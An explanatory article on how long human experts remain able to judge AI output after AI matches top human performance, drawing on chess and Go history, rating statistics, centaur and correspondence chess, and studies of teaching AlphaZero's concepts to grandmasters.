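# How long people can judge AI output after it reaches expert level

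## What it means to be able to judge an AI's output

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now match or beat the best people at a growing list of tasks, including chess, Go, poker, programming contests and parts of mathematics. Before a system reaches that level, an expert can look at its move or proof and see what is wrong with it. Afterwards, nobody can judge its work from a position of greater skill. Experts can usually still tell its good outputs from its bad ones for a while, but in some fields they eventually lost that ability.

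How long people can judge AI output after it reaches expert level matters for AI safety because people's judgments are still used to train and test AI systems, especially on work that has no answer key, such as open-ended writing. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that once tasks approach expert difficulty, the people grading the outputs may need a model's help to find the errors.

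### Five ways to judge

"Judging" covers several activities, and a person can lose one of them while keeping another.

The simplest way to judge an output is to use it and see what happens, as a cook does by trying a recipe and tasting the dish. The result can show whether the whole worked without showing whether each part was right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out that anyone can see who won a chess game, but people cannot establish whether a superhuman program's individual moves were right. The paper found errors that a novice could recognise in Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far above human level and has a long record of victories. One test used 200,000 artificial positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board cannot change who is winning. Doing so still shifted the program's evaluation, a number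 between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win, by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of the positions. In a position from a real master-level game, playing the move that Leela recommended cut its estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to 0%.

A judge can also compare two outputs and pick the better one. This is less demanding than grading on an absolute scale, and the judge doesn't need to be able to produce the work. *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives the example of people recognising the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to explain it or write it. But comparison works only while the judge can see a difference. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim argues that a chess grandmaster could not necessarily tell, just by playing against them, a program slightly better than people from one that was vastly better.

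A judge can check a proof or a computer program step by step, confirming that each line follows from the ones before. This takes more patience than insight, since a reader can confirm every line of a proof without understanding why the theorem is true.

A judge can also follow an explanation, asking why the output is right and seeing whether the account makes sense, perhaps without verifying every detail. An explanation can be convincing but wrong. It can also get worse while the answers get better. In *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that training language models only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems can make their written solutions harder to follow and check.

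The last way to judge output is an outside check, a test that does not depend on a person's opinion. Examples are a game result, a laboratory experiment, a test suite (prepared inputs on which a program must give the right answers) and a proof checker (software that verifies every step of a proof in a formal language). This partly overlaps with judging by result, since a checkmate is both. They differ when a result needs interpreting. If a patient recovers after a treatment, the doctor still has to decide whether the treatment was the reason. A controlled trial makes that decision depend much less on the doctor's opinion.

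Outside checks still involve people, who write the rules of the game or choose the test inputs, and Yang and colleagues note that such signals may still depend on these human-made parts. For example, a test suite that never tries an empty list can pass a program that crashes on one. This is a false positive, a wrong output that a check accepts as right. Formal tools have the same weakness in their inputs. According to Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, people who rely on these tools must still understand how the tool behaves and verify that they have specified its input properly.

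### Why checking can be easier than producing

A person who wants the factors of 8,051 and knows no shortcut tries the prime numbers in order, starting with 2, 3 and 5. Twenty-two of them fail before 83 works. Someone given the answer, 83 × 97, can check it with one multiplication. The difference becomes enormous with much larger numbers. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) describes problems whose solutions take a split second to confirm but are practically impossible to find. RSA encryption, which the security of the internet depends on, relies on this difference.

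Anyone who can reliably check solutions can also produce one by proposing candidates and testing them until one passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) concludes that the gap between producing and checking is the effort this search takes. Whether a clever method can always avoid the search is, roughly, the "P versus NP" question in computer science. The argument requires an exact check. If the check is only someone's approximate sense of quality, picking the candidate that seems best raises the average quality but guarantees nothing about any particular pick.

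Many tasks, unlike factoring, are not much easier to check than to do. The AI researcher Jason Wei describes how tasks vary in this respect in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A finished sudoku is trivial to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, marking a competition problem is instant, and good test cases similarly speed up checking code. But someone has to be able to prepare the answer key or test cases, and that gets harder as the tasks approach the limit of what people can do.

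How hard an output is to judge also depends on what the producer hands over. Anyone can multiply two large primes and claim that the product has exactly two prime factors. That claim is hard to check for a judge who has to factor the product, but easy for one who is also given the factors.

A chess move might give up a pawn for an advantage that shows 40 moves later. The claim that this move is sound covers every reply the opponent could make, and every reply after that, whereas one pair of factors settles the question about 8,051. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, puts the number of legal moves in a typical position at between 30 and 40. At 35, forty moves by each side give about 10^123 possible continuations, and playing the game out tests one of them. Strong players ignore nearly all the rest, but judging the move means deciding which ones to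 ignore.

Refuting a claim can be far easier than establishing it. In a game, for example, one winning reply is enough to show that a move was bad. Marro and colleagues base a testing method on this difference. They argue that checking a 50-page proof from end to end may be infeasible, while deciding whether one allegedly faulty step fails is often manageable. In their method, AI models attack each other's answers, and people judge only the specific errors alleged, and only when a panel of other models cannot agree. An upheld objection shows that the answer is wrong. If no objection succeeds, the answer may still contain an error that the available critics missed. The method also requires a field in which errors can be clearly demonstrated, for example by a counterexample or a failed test, so it is mostly unsuited to matters of taste. It is part of scalable oversight, the search for methods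 that let a weaker judge assess a stronger AI system correctly.

### Parity and the three ends of the window

No accepted standard exists for determining when people stopped being able to judge AI output, so the terms below are working definitions for comparing fields.

*Parity* is the point at which an AI system first performs as well as the best people at a task under agreed conditions. Suppose the best taxi drivers in a city race a navigation app over a hundred trips, starting from the same places at the same times. The app reaches parity when its average time matches theirs. The conditions matter because an app might reach parity in ordinary traffic years before it does in snow.

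The *window* is the time between parity and the point when people can no longer judge the system's output. It starts at the top of the human range, so it differs from the time a system takes to climb from beginner to champion, which the research group AI Impacts has measured for several tasks. The window's length depends on which of three possible endpoints is used.

The *end of unaided judgment* comes when experts without machine help can no longer reliably tell the system's good outputs from its bad ones. For example, if a driver is shown a fast route and a slow route from the app, unaided judgment has ended when she picks the fast one hardly more often than a coin toss would. Accuracy usually falls toward 50% gradually, so giving a single date requires choosing a threshold. Experts can also mistake good outputs for bad ones, as well as bad for good. Manheim imagines a system that detects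 a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one. If the system is scored against the doctors' opinion, its correct detection counts as an error.

The *end of useful human help* comes when a person working with the system does no better than the system alone. For example, a driver using a navigation app might overrule it when she thinks she knows better. Her help is worth having as long as this gets her there sooner, on average, than obeying the app every time. She may well be useful in this way after she can no longer grade whole routes, since knowing about one closed street is enough.

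The *end of human understanding* comes when nobody can follow why an output is right, even with tools, and people trust it because of an outside check. The driver has all the traffic data on a screen and unlimited time, but neither she nor anyone else can see why the detour past the docks is faster. She takes it because it keeps turning out faster when she times it. Chess endgames are a real case that comes close. Regan describes tables, computed in Moscow, that give perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. The longest win in them takes 545 moves, and many wins with only six pieces are already commonly considered too subtle and painstaking for a person to carry out. People can believe in such a win because the calculation was exhaustive.

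The three ends need not come in this order, or come at all. Chess endgame tables went beyond what people could understand while grandmasters could still beat computers at the full game.

The post-comprehension regime is the closest thing to a published standard. Marro and colleagues define it as the situation in which current benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, no longer measure significant improvements in the leading models. At least one of four conditions then holds: people cannot reliably write hard enough questions, cannot practically verify a reference answer, cannot evaluate whole answers, or cannot tell a difficult question from a badly posed one. The second and third conditions are close to the end of unaided judgment. But the definition is about measuring progress, and any one condition is enough to meet it, so it does not give separate dates for judging, helping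 and understanding.

People can also regain the ability to judge output by learning. Chess players long believed that a rook defending against a queen had to stay close to its king. Ken Thompson, who programmed the chess machine Belle, tabulated this endgame and found that the rook could often run away and hold out for up to 31 moves. In 1978 he challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with the queen against the computer's defence within the 50 moves allowed by the rules. Browne failed. He then studied the endgame at length, tried again and, according to Regan, captured the rook on move 50. Simplifying the output can also restore people's ability to judge it. Kirchner and colleagues proposed a way of training models to recover some of the clarity they had lost when trained for correct answers.

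### Reading an Elo rating

In games, the usual evidence for parity is the Elo rating, a number for playing strength that statisticians compute from results. Differences between ratings predict scores. If d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal players expect 0.5 points a game. A player rated 200 points below the opponent expects about 0.24.

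The highest rating any person has held on the World Chess Federation's list is 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014. A chess program rated 3,558, which is typical of the strongest programs on lists where only programs compete, would be 676 points ahead of him. Dividing 676 by 400 gives 1.69, and 10^1.69 is about 49, so Carlsen's expected score against the program is 1/50, or 2 points in 100 games, such as four draws and 96 losses.

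That calculation treats the two ratings as if they came from one list, but they come from different lists. The formula uses only differences, so adding 500 points to every player on a list would leave all its predictions unchanged. Two lists share a scale only if players on one play those on the other often enough, and Regan notes that games between computers do not count toward human ratings. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which began rating programs in 1984, tried to connect the two scales using several hundred tournament games between computers and people. In the mid-1990s it still warned that American ratings ran about 150 points above Swedish ones. An error of that size in joining the lists would change Carlsen's predicted 2 points in 100 to about 5 or about 1.

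More games against people would not easily repair the link. As the programs improved, SSDF found it harder to arrange meaningful matches with human players, and its testers considered a match statistically worthless if the players' ratings differed by more than 400 points.

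## Chess: from the 1997 defeat to the end of useful human help

Because the human and computer rating scales are so poorly connected, chess has two defensible dates for parity, nine years apart.

### Two dates for parity

In May 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It won two games, lost one and drew three. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, attribute the victory largely to the speed of Deep Blue's hardware, which could calculate 200 million moves a second.

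Six games is a very small sample. If two equal players draw half their games and win a quarter each, a given player will score at least 3½ points, Deep Blue's score, in about 39% of six-game matches. Blunders made such matches even harder to interpret. *Gentlemen, Stop Your Engines!* (Haworth, 2007) lists Kasparov's blunder in the last game of 1997 and one by a later champion, Vladimir Kramnik, who missed a checkmate in one move against the program Deep Fritz. Haworth thought one person's form at the time was a poor measure of what people in general can do.

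The later date comes from ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the crossing in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish rating list, 51 points above Kasparov's 2851, the highest human rating up to then. That lead predicts an average score of about 0.57 points a game for Rybka if the two ratings are on the same scale, but Haworth warned in 2007 that they are not.

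The top rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in 2020, or about 47 points a year. If the list was off by 150 points, the size of the discrepancy its compilers had warned about in the 1990s, the crossing would move about three years earlier or later. Bilalić and colleagues report that by the early 2000s top players were saying they could not outmatch the best programs running on ordinary PCs, which favours an earlier date. Parity probably came in the first half of that decade, but 1997 and 2006 are the dates marked by definite events, so both serve below as starting points for the window.

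### Teams of a person and an engine

A person who loses to an engine (a chess program) may still be useful as its partner. In freestyle chess, players may use computers without restriction during the game, and enthusiasts call a team of human and computer a centaur. Some of the world's top players tried the format in León, Spain, between 1998 and 2002. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight much larger online tournaments from 2005 to 2008, as engines were passing the best human ratings.

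Kenneth Regan's study *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* examines whether freestyle teams played better than engines did by themselves. It covers 4,374 performances of at least 100 moves each, from freestyle events, engine tournaments and correspondence championships. Regan evaluated the moves with Stockfish 4, an engine released in August 2013. He had used Rybka 3 in an earlier version of the study, but many of the teams had played with older versions of Rybka, and an engine's evaluations might well be biased toward moves that its predecessors suggested. During the freestyle years, only Stockfish's predecessor, Glaurung, existed.

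Regan measured the quality of play in three ways:

- the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's choice
- the average error per move, meaning how much worse the chosen move was than Stockfish's choice, in pawns, by Stockfish's own evaluation
- the same error scaled to the state of the game, because players make larger errors once they are ahead or behind, even by half a pawn

The main comparison was between 850 performances by freestyle teams and 849 by engines alone. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places for matching Stockfish, including 8 of the top 10. On both measures of error, they took slightly less than half of the top places.

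These results are compatible, because a player can match more often and still lose more on average. A team that matches on 70 moves out of 100 and gives away 0.2 pawns on each of the other 30 has an average error of 0.06 pawns. An engine that matches on 60 and gives away 0.1 pawns on each of the other 40 has an average error of 0.04. Matching is the cruder measure. Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta note in *Chess Performance Benchmarking* that it counts an error of 0.01 pawns the same as an error of a whole pawn, and that a match on a forced move is no evidence of skill.

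In Regan's data, the freestyle teams did worse than engines on error because of the games from CEGT, which runs long matches between engines. Those games had much lower error than games from the official computer championships. CEGT's engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, while the freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 15 to 30 seconds a move, so some of CEGT's advantage may come from extra thinking time.

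People therefore seem unlikely to have held their engines back in 2005–2008. It is harder to say how much they contributed, because a team could consult several engines and run them on better hardware, and either might have raised its matching rate without any chess skill. A better-controlled test would give a grandmaster and a novice identical equipment and tell the novice to always play the engine's top-ranked move.

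### Correspondence chess after neural networks

Correspondence chess should give people the best chance to help an engine, because players have days to think about each move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. Before engines were strong, the best players won by wide margins. The American player Jon Edwards recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards had nine more wins than losses in a North American event in 1996.

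For some time after parity, a hard-working player could still find moves that engines missed. In Edwards's game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, the engines of the day recommended that White castle, which kept an extra pawn but led to an endgame that Black could hold. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a different endgame, which was winning but too far off for the engines to find. In 2017 he surprised Evgeny Lobanov, the reigning Russian correspondence champion, with a bishop move on move 12. The move appears to lose a piece, and its point becomes clear only several moves later. Edwards describes it as "human inspired and computer confirmed".

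Later engines used neural networks, which learn to evaluate positions from large numbers of games. When Edwards checked his old correspondence games with such engines, he found serious errors in nearly all of them. He won the 32nd world championship, which ended in October 2022, with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. In a US Chess forum thread, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, one contributor noticed that only the last-placed player had won or lost more than two games. The contributor checked a couple of that player's losses with Stockfish and found the final positions even, so the player had probably lost them for some reason other than his play. Another contributor recalled a recent tournament with 54 draws and one decisive game.

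Edwards's best evidence that a person still matters is a game he drew against Sergey Osipov in the championship final. Playing White, he planned to make Black push one pawn, a square at a time, until he could regroup and break through on the other side of the board. By his count, it took 37 moves to get the pawn to b5. He believed he could force it further, but only by playing more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw. He tried another plan, and the game ended on move 119. Edwards thinks that long manoeuvres like this, in positions where the pawns are locked, may be the main hope people have left.

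Other chess enthusiasts doubt it. They attribute success at this level to computing power and avoiding mistakes, and argue that a plan no strong engine would consider is probably bad. The reply is that an engine can be better than any person in nearly every position and still miss an idea that takes more moves to work than the engine can search. Osipov held the draw, so the game doesn't settle the disagreement.

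Since then, draws have become almost universal. By 23 August 2026, twenty months into the 34th world championship final, players had finished 54% of the games, and all of them were draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). A few of the remaining games may still produce a winner, since games in which a player still has winning chances tend to last longest.

People still play, and entries for the preliminary rounds of the world championship were up by about 23% on 2025. But the organisers are looking for ways to get decisive games. One experimental event for highly rated players, mentioned in Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws*, starts from lopsided opening positions. The main championship for engines uses the same method, according to a chess column in The Spectator. The ICCF's rules committee also discussed a division without engines, but it did not get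 majority support, according to the ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director*.

So many draws make it hard to date the end of useful human help. If best play by both sides leads to a draw, as these results suggest, then a person who improves on an engine that is already good enough to draw will still only draw. The computer scientist Søren Riis (2006) anticipated this in *Computer analysis of world champions*, where he imagined engines so strong that essentially all their games would be drawn, even when one side had much less time than the other. Once that happens, the result of a game no longer shows which player understood more, and chess loses much of its independent check on who played better.

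### A weak judge of strong players

Riis was writing about a different experiment, which bears on how well a judge can assess more skilled players. In 2006 Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko, of the University of Ljubljana, used an engine called Crafty to compare fourteen world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Kramnik. Crafty was rated about 2620, lower than many of the players it assessed. It searched 12 plies ahead, or six moves by each side. Each player's score was the average difference, in pawns, between Crafty's evaluations of the move he chose and the move it ranked best. José Raúl Capablanca, champion from 1921 to 1927, came first.

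Many readers thought the engine, Crafty, was too weak to judge world champions. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) tested this partly by cutting its search to as little as two plies. Champions whose scores were well apart from the rest kept their places, with Capablanca at the top, Steinitz at the bottom and Max Euwe near the bottom. The team also drew 100 random samples of 500 positions, and Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and search depth. Guid and Bratko's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* reports similar rankings from three stronger engines. Only players with close scores changed places. For example, Crafty ranked Anatoly Karpov above Kasparov, while Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov higher.

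Guid and Bratko explained why this works in a reply that appeared alongside Riis's criticism. Let p be the probability that a player finds the best move, c the probability that the judge finds it, and n the number of inferior moves available, all equally likely as mistakes. If the player and the judge err independently, they agree on a move with probability

agreement = p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − c) / n

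The first term covers positions where the judge and the player both find the best move, and the second covers those where both happen to pick the same wrong one. Suppose a judge finds the best move 70% of the time and each position has ten inferior moves. Players who find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time will agree with this judge on 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9% of moves. These figures are far below the players' true rates, but they rank the players correctly. The third player gains no advantage from having the same skill as the judge.

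Each gap of ten percentage points has shrunk to 6.7, and a worse judge would shrink it further. Haworth calculated that the order reverses only if c, the judge's chance of being right, falls below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of inferior moves. With ten inferior moves, the judge would have to be right less than one time in eleven, which is worse than choosing at random.

By the same numbers, this judge does badly on single moves. It disagrees with the 90% player on 36.7% of moves. On 27% of all moves, the player finds the best move and the judge misses it, so when the judge marks one of this player's moves as a mistake, it is wrong about 74% of the time. Its verdicts become useful only over many moves. To separate the 90% player from the 80% player with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors), it needs about 430 moves from each.

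Riis wrote that letting the chess program Crafty choose the greatest champion was like having a tone-deaf judge choose the greatest composer, and he gave real examples of its bad verdicts. Crafty penalized Bobby Fischer 0.41 pawns for a rook capture against Bent Larsen that was the only clear way to win. It penalized Kasparov more than two pawns for a crushing bishop move against Nigel Short in 2001, and did not rank it among its top twenty moves.

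Averaging can cancel out many of these errors if they affect all players equally, but the formula only assumes that they do. Regan and colleagues point out that the method tends to favor players who keep the game quiet over those who seek complications. Suppose the 80% player reaches simpler positions, in which the judge finds the best move 85% of the time instead of 70%. The player's agreement with the judge rises to 68.3%, above the 90% player's 63.3%, so the method ranks the weaker player higher. Guid and Bratko accept that Capablanca's first place partly reflects his preference for simple positions. Regan and colleagues accept that the ranking may be nearly right, but think the argument supports only the order of some pairs of players, and with less confidence. The method also cannot rank anyone above the judge, Crafty, which agrees with itself on every move and so would have ranked above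 all fourteen champions.

The formula also applies to human judges. A grandmaster with the same 70% success rate could in principle rank two engines by how often each played the move the grandmaster would have chosen. But strong engines differ so little that this would take far more moves. If one finds the best move 99% of the time and the other 98%, separating them with the same confidence takes about 38,000 moves from each, compared with 430 before. The grandmaster's errors would also have to be independent of which engine was playing, which is doubtful if one engine tends to play into the kind of position that people misjudge.

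### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A person who can't find or recognise an engine's best moves may still be able to learn why those moves are good. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* using AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers searched those numbers for possible concepts, which they defined as patterns that were stronger along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along the lines it considered and rejected. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it and checked whether the weaker version then chose AlphaZero's move in new examples. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then compared the rest with human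 games and removed 27.1% of them because they were not new enough.

Four grandmasters then worked through puzzles based on the surviving concepts: Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh, who became world champion in 2024. Each first tried to solve a set of positions, then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred line of play, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

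| Grandmaster (anonymous in the results) | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages come from small numbers. Each player attempted 12 or 16 puzzles before the lesson and as many after it. Together they solved 13 of 52 before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it, and the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. The puzzles before and after were different and may not have been equally hard. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so some of the gain could have come from getting used to the type of puzzle.

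The players' comments are in some ways better evidence of understanding than their scores. In one position, AlphaZero put a bishop where a pawn could chase it away, and then retreated. This drew Black's pawn forward, creating a weakness that made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the retreat square, which looks equivalent but doesn't draw the pawn forward. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" and explained what the pawn's advance had changed. This player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

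Other ideas did not transfer. One concept involved playing for space while a pawn down. Before any teaching, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle based on this concept. After the teaching, he rejected AlphaZero's move in another because he worried about a reply that AlphaZero had an answer to. The players also saw only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability. Many of the discarded candidates were probably familiar ideas or quirks of one position, but any that were too hard to teach would also have been discarded.

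Learning a few ideas in a study also does not necessarily mean playing better. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that the quality of these decisions had mostly improved steadily over four decades. Neural-network engines had not yet made a significant difference to the very best players, although Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had changed his style.

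### Dating the three ends

There is only indirect evidence of when experts stopped being able to judge engine moves unaided. In 2004, when engines were already at about the level of the top players, Peter Leko refuted a computer-prepared line at the board during a world championship game. An expert without a machine could therefore still catch a serious engine error. By 2023 that ability had become unreliable in difficult positions. Schut and colleagues noticed that, even after a lesson, their grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's better move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose a different one.

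People therefore lost the ability to judge engine play unaided sometime between 2004 and 2023. Counted from Deep Blue's match, the period in which they could still do so lasted 7 to 26 years. Counted from 2006, it lasted at most 17 years and possibly no time at all. People did not lose the ability completely, since engines still make occasional errors that a novice can spot, as Fluri and colleagues showed with Leela.

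Useful human help ended later, if it has ended. People were probably still helping freestyle teams in 2008, when that series of tournaments stopped. In correspondence chess, Edwards's win over Lobanov extends the period to 2017, and Edwards's account suggests that opportunities for people to help had nearly gone by 2023. That puts the end 20 to 26 years after 1997, or 11 to 17 years after 2006. The period was probably shorter in faster games, where nobody has time to work out a 40-move plan. The 2023 date is uncertain because a person who still adds a little to an engine in correspondence chess would now have almost no way of showing it.

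People can still understand much of computer chess, though some endgame tables are beyond anyone's understanding. In 2023, at least 17 years after computers matched the best human players, grandmasters who saw AlphaZero's analysis could often explain why its moves were good.

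## Go: superhuman play with a flaw that people could exploit

Professional Go players seem to have lost the ability to judge the best programs unaided within about a year and a half of parity, much sooner than chess players did. Six years after parity, researchers found that programs far stronger than any professional would make a blunder that amateurs easily avoid.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it.

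### The match with Lee Sedol

AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, combined neural networks with search. One network, first trained on human games, proposed moves. Another estimated the probability of winning from a position. The search looked ahead along the most promising lines. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

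Five games are weak evidence, since a player facing an equal would win at least four of them about 19% of the time. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers to date top human-level play to 2017. That May, AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, and in October DeepMind revealed a newer version that had beaten the May version in 89 of 100 games. Grace reasons that the newer version was better than Ke Jie as long as the May version would have beaten him in more than 11% of games. This assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A will also beat C, which later turned out not to hold for every Go program. The window below starts in March 2016 because starting it in May 2017 would leave almost no window.

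Move 37 of game two shows how professionals judged AlphaGo during play. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone to press on it from above. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, called it "creative" and "unique", and Lee took unusually long to answer. Another professional, An Younggil, found it rare and intriguing but thought Lee's reply was exquisite. The professionals could see that the move was unusual but could not tell that it was winning. Halfway through the game, the commentators still could not tell who was ahead. According to DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, AlphaGo's estimate already strongly favoured AlphaGo by then.

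Google reported afterwards that a human player would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing move 37. This figure measures only how unusual the move was, though people often cite it as a sign of the move's brilliance. Lee's best move of the match, in game four, had the same 1 in 10,000 chance. Fan Hui, in an account published by Google Arts & Culture, also describes how unusual move 37 was when he says it went "against all conventional teaching".

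Later in game two, AlphaGo's move 167 looked like a blatant mistake to the commentators. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning and ignored the margin, so it would take a 99% chance of winning by 1½ points over an 80% chance of winning by 20. A professional counting points would mark such a move as an error. An Younggil suggested that AlphaGo's slack-looking moves might be better read as declarations of victory. That reading is reasonable when the player is ahead, but anyone who applies it to every slack-looking move will never catch a real mistake.

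Game four contained real mistakes. The commentators thought Lee was losing when, at move 78, he wedged a stone into the centre. Gu Li, another leading professional, had not foreseen the move. AlphaGo replied badly at move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at 70%. That estimate did not collapse until move 87, and AlphaGo then played a series of very bad moves. Professionals easily recognised these as bad, and AlphaGo eventually resigned. In game five, which AlphaGo won, Redmond suspected that it had missed a standard tactical pattern that people learn to recognise. So when AI was on a par with experts, they could still catch some serious errors, but they could not reliably tell who was winning.

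### From Master to AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) rated successive versions of AlphaGo by playing them against each other at five seconds a move.

| Version | Elo rating | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, 29 December 2016 to 4 January 2017; beat Ke Jie 3–0, May 2017 |
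| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 and AlphaGo Master 89–11, published October 2017 |

Master's 60 wins are much stronger evidence of superhuman play than the match with Lee. If its opponents had even a 5% chance of winning each game, the chance of them losing all 60 would be less than one in twenty. The ratings of the later versions are harder to compare with human ratings. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the highest human rating at no more than 3,900 and notes that a rating like AlphaGo Zero's can be measured only against other programs, because people would lose every game. If the human and program scales match, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

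Professionals could lose every game and still recognise good moves, so the way AlphaGo Zero learned is better evidence that they couldn't. It began with random moves, played only against itself and used no human games. It surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted professional moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

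A judge who ranked these two programs by how often they agreed with professionals would therefore have picked the weaker one. In chess, a judge could in principle rank stronger players by how often they agreed with the judge's own choices, if the judge's errors were independent of theirs. A network trained on human games does not meet that condition because it learns human errors along with human skill.

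AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. Ke Jie concluded from the new programs that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (quoted in Gobet and Sala, 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*).

### Whether professionals improved

Professionals soon began to study with such programs. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. They scored every move with KataGo, a free superhuman program released in 2019:

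quality = 100% − (winning chance after KataGo's move − winning chance after the player's move)

If KataGo's choice would give a 62% chance of winning and the player's move gives 59%, the move scores 97%.

The average quality of players' moves had been nearly flat for 66 years and rose after 2016. Players also began to depart from previously played sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues called a move novel if it was the first in its game to produce a sequence that no earlier game in the data contained. Before 2016, novel moves scored 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which left novel moves about 0.09 points worse.

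TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player who trains with AI, concludes from the same data in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025) that AI has had minimal impact on human performance. But each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 percentage points a move adds about 18 percentage points to a player's chance of winning. This assumes that KataGo plays out the rest of the game for both sides. Much of the advantage could disappear between people, who make larger errors later in the game.

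Memorising the programs' openings explains at most part of the rise. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, and by then 99% of games had left every known sequence. Access to AI was probably the cause. Bilalić and colleagues describe a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly while their peers did.

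Because KataGo supplied the scores, the study can show only that professionals' moves came closer to what KataGo rates as good play. The professionals had been learning from programs trained in much the same way as KataGo, so their scores would rise whether they had become better players or had merely learned to play like the programs. Leaving out the moves that matched KataGo's choice does not rule out either explanation, since a player who has learned which shapes the programs rate highly will often find KataGo's second choice. Results between professionals don't help either, because if everyone improves equally, nobody wins more often. KataGo's overwhelming record makes it likely that most of its evaluations are sound and that much of the improvement is real, but the size of the improvement depends on those evaluations being right.

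Later work has the same limitation. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a position by how much an extra move changes KataGo's predictions of who will own each part of the board. Its robustness tests vary how deeply KataGo searches and how the extra moves are chosen, but they all use KataGo to analyse games it played against itself.

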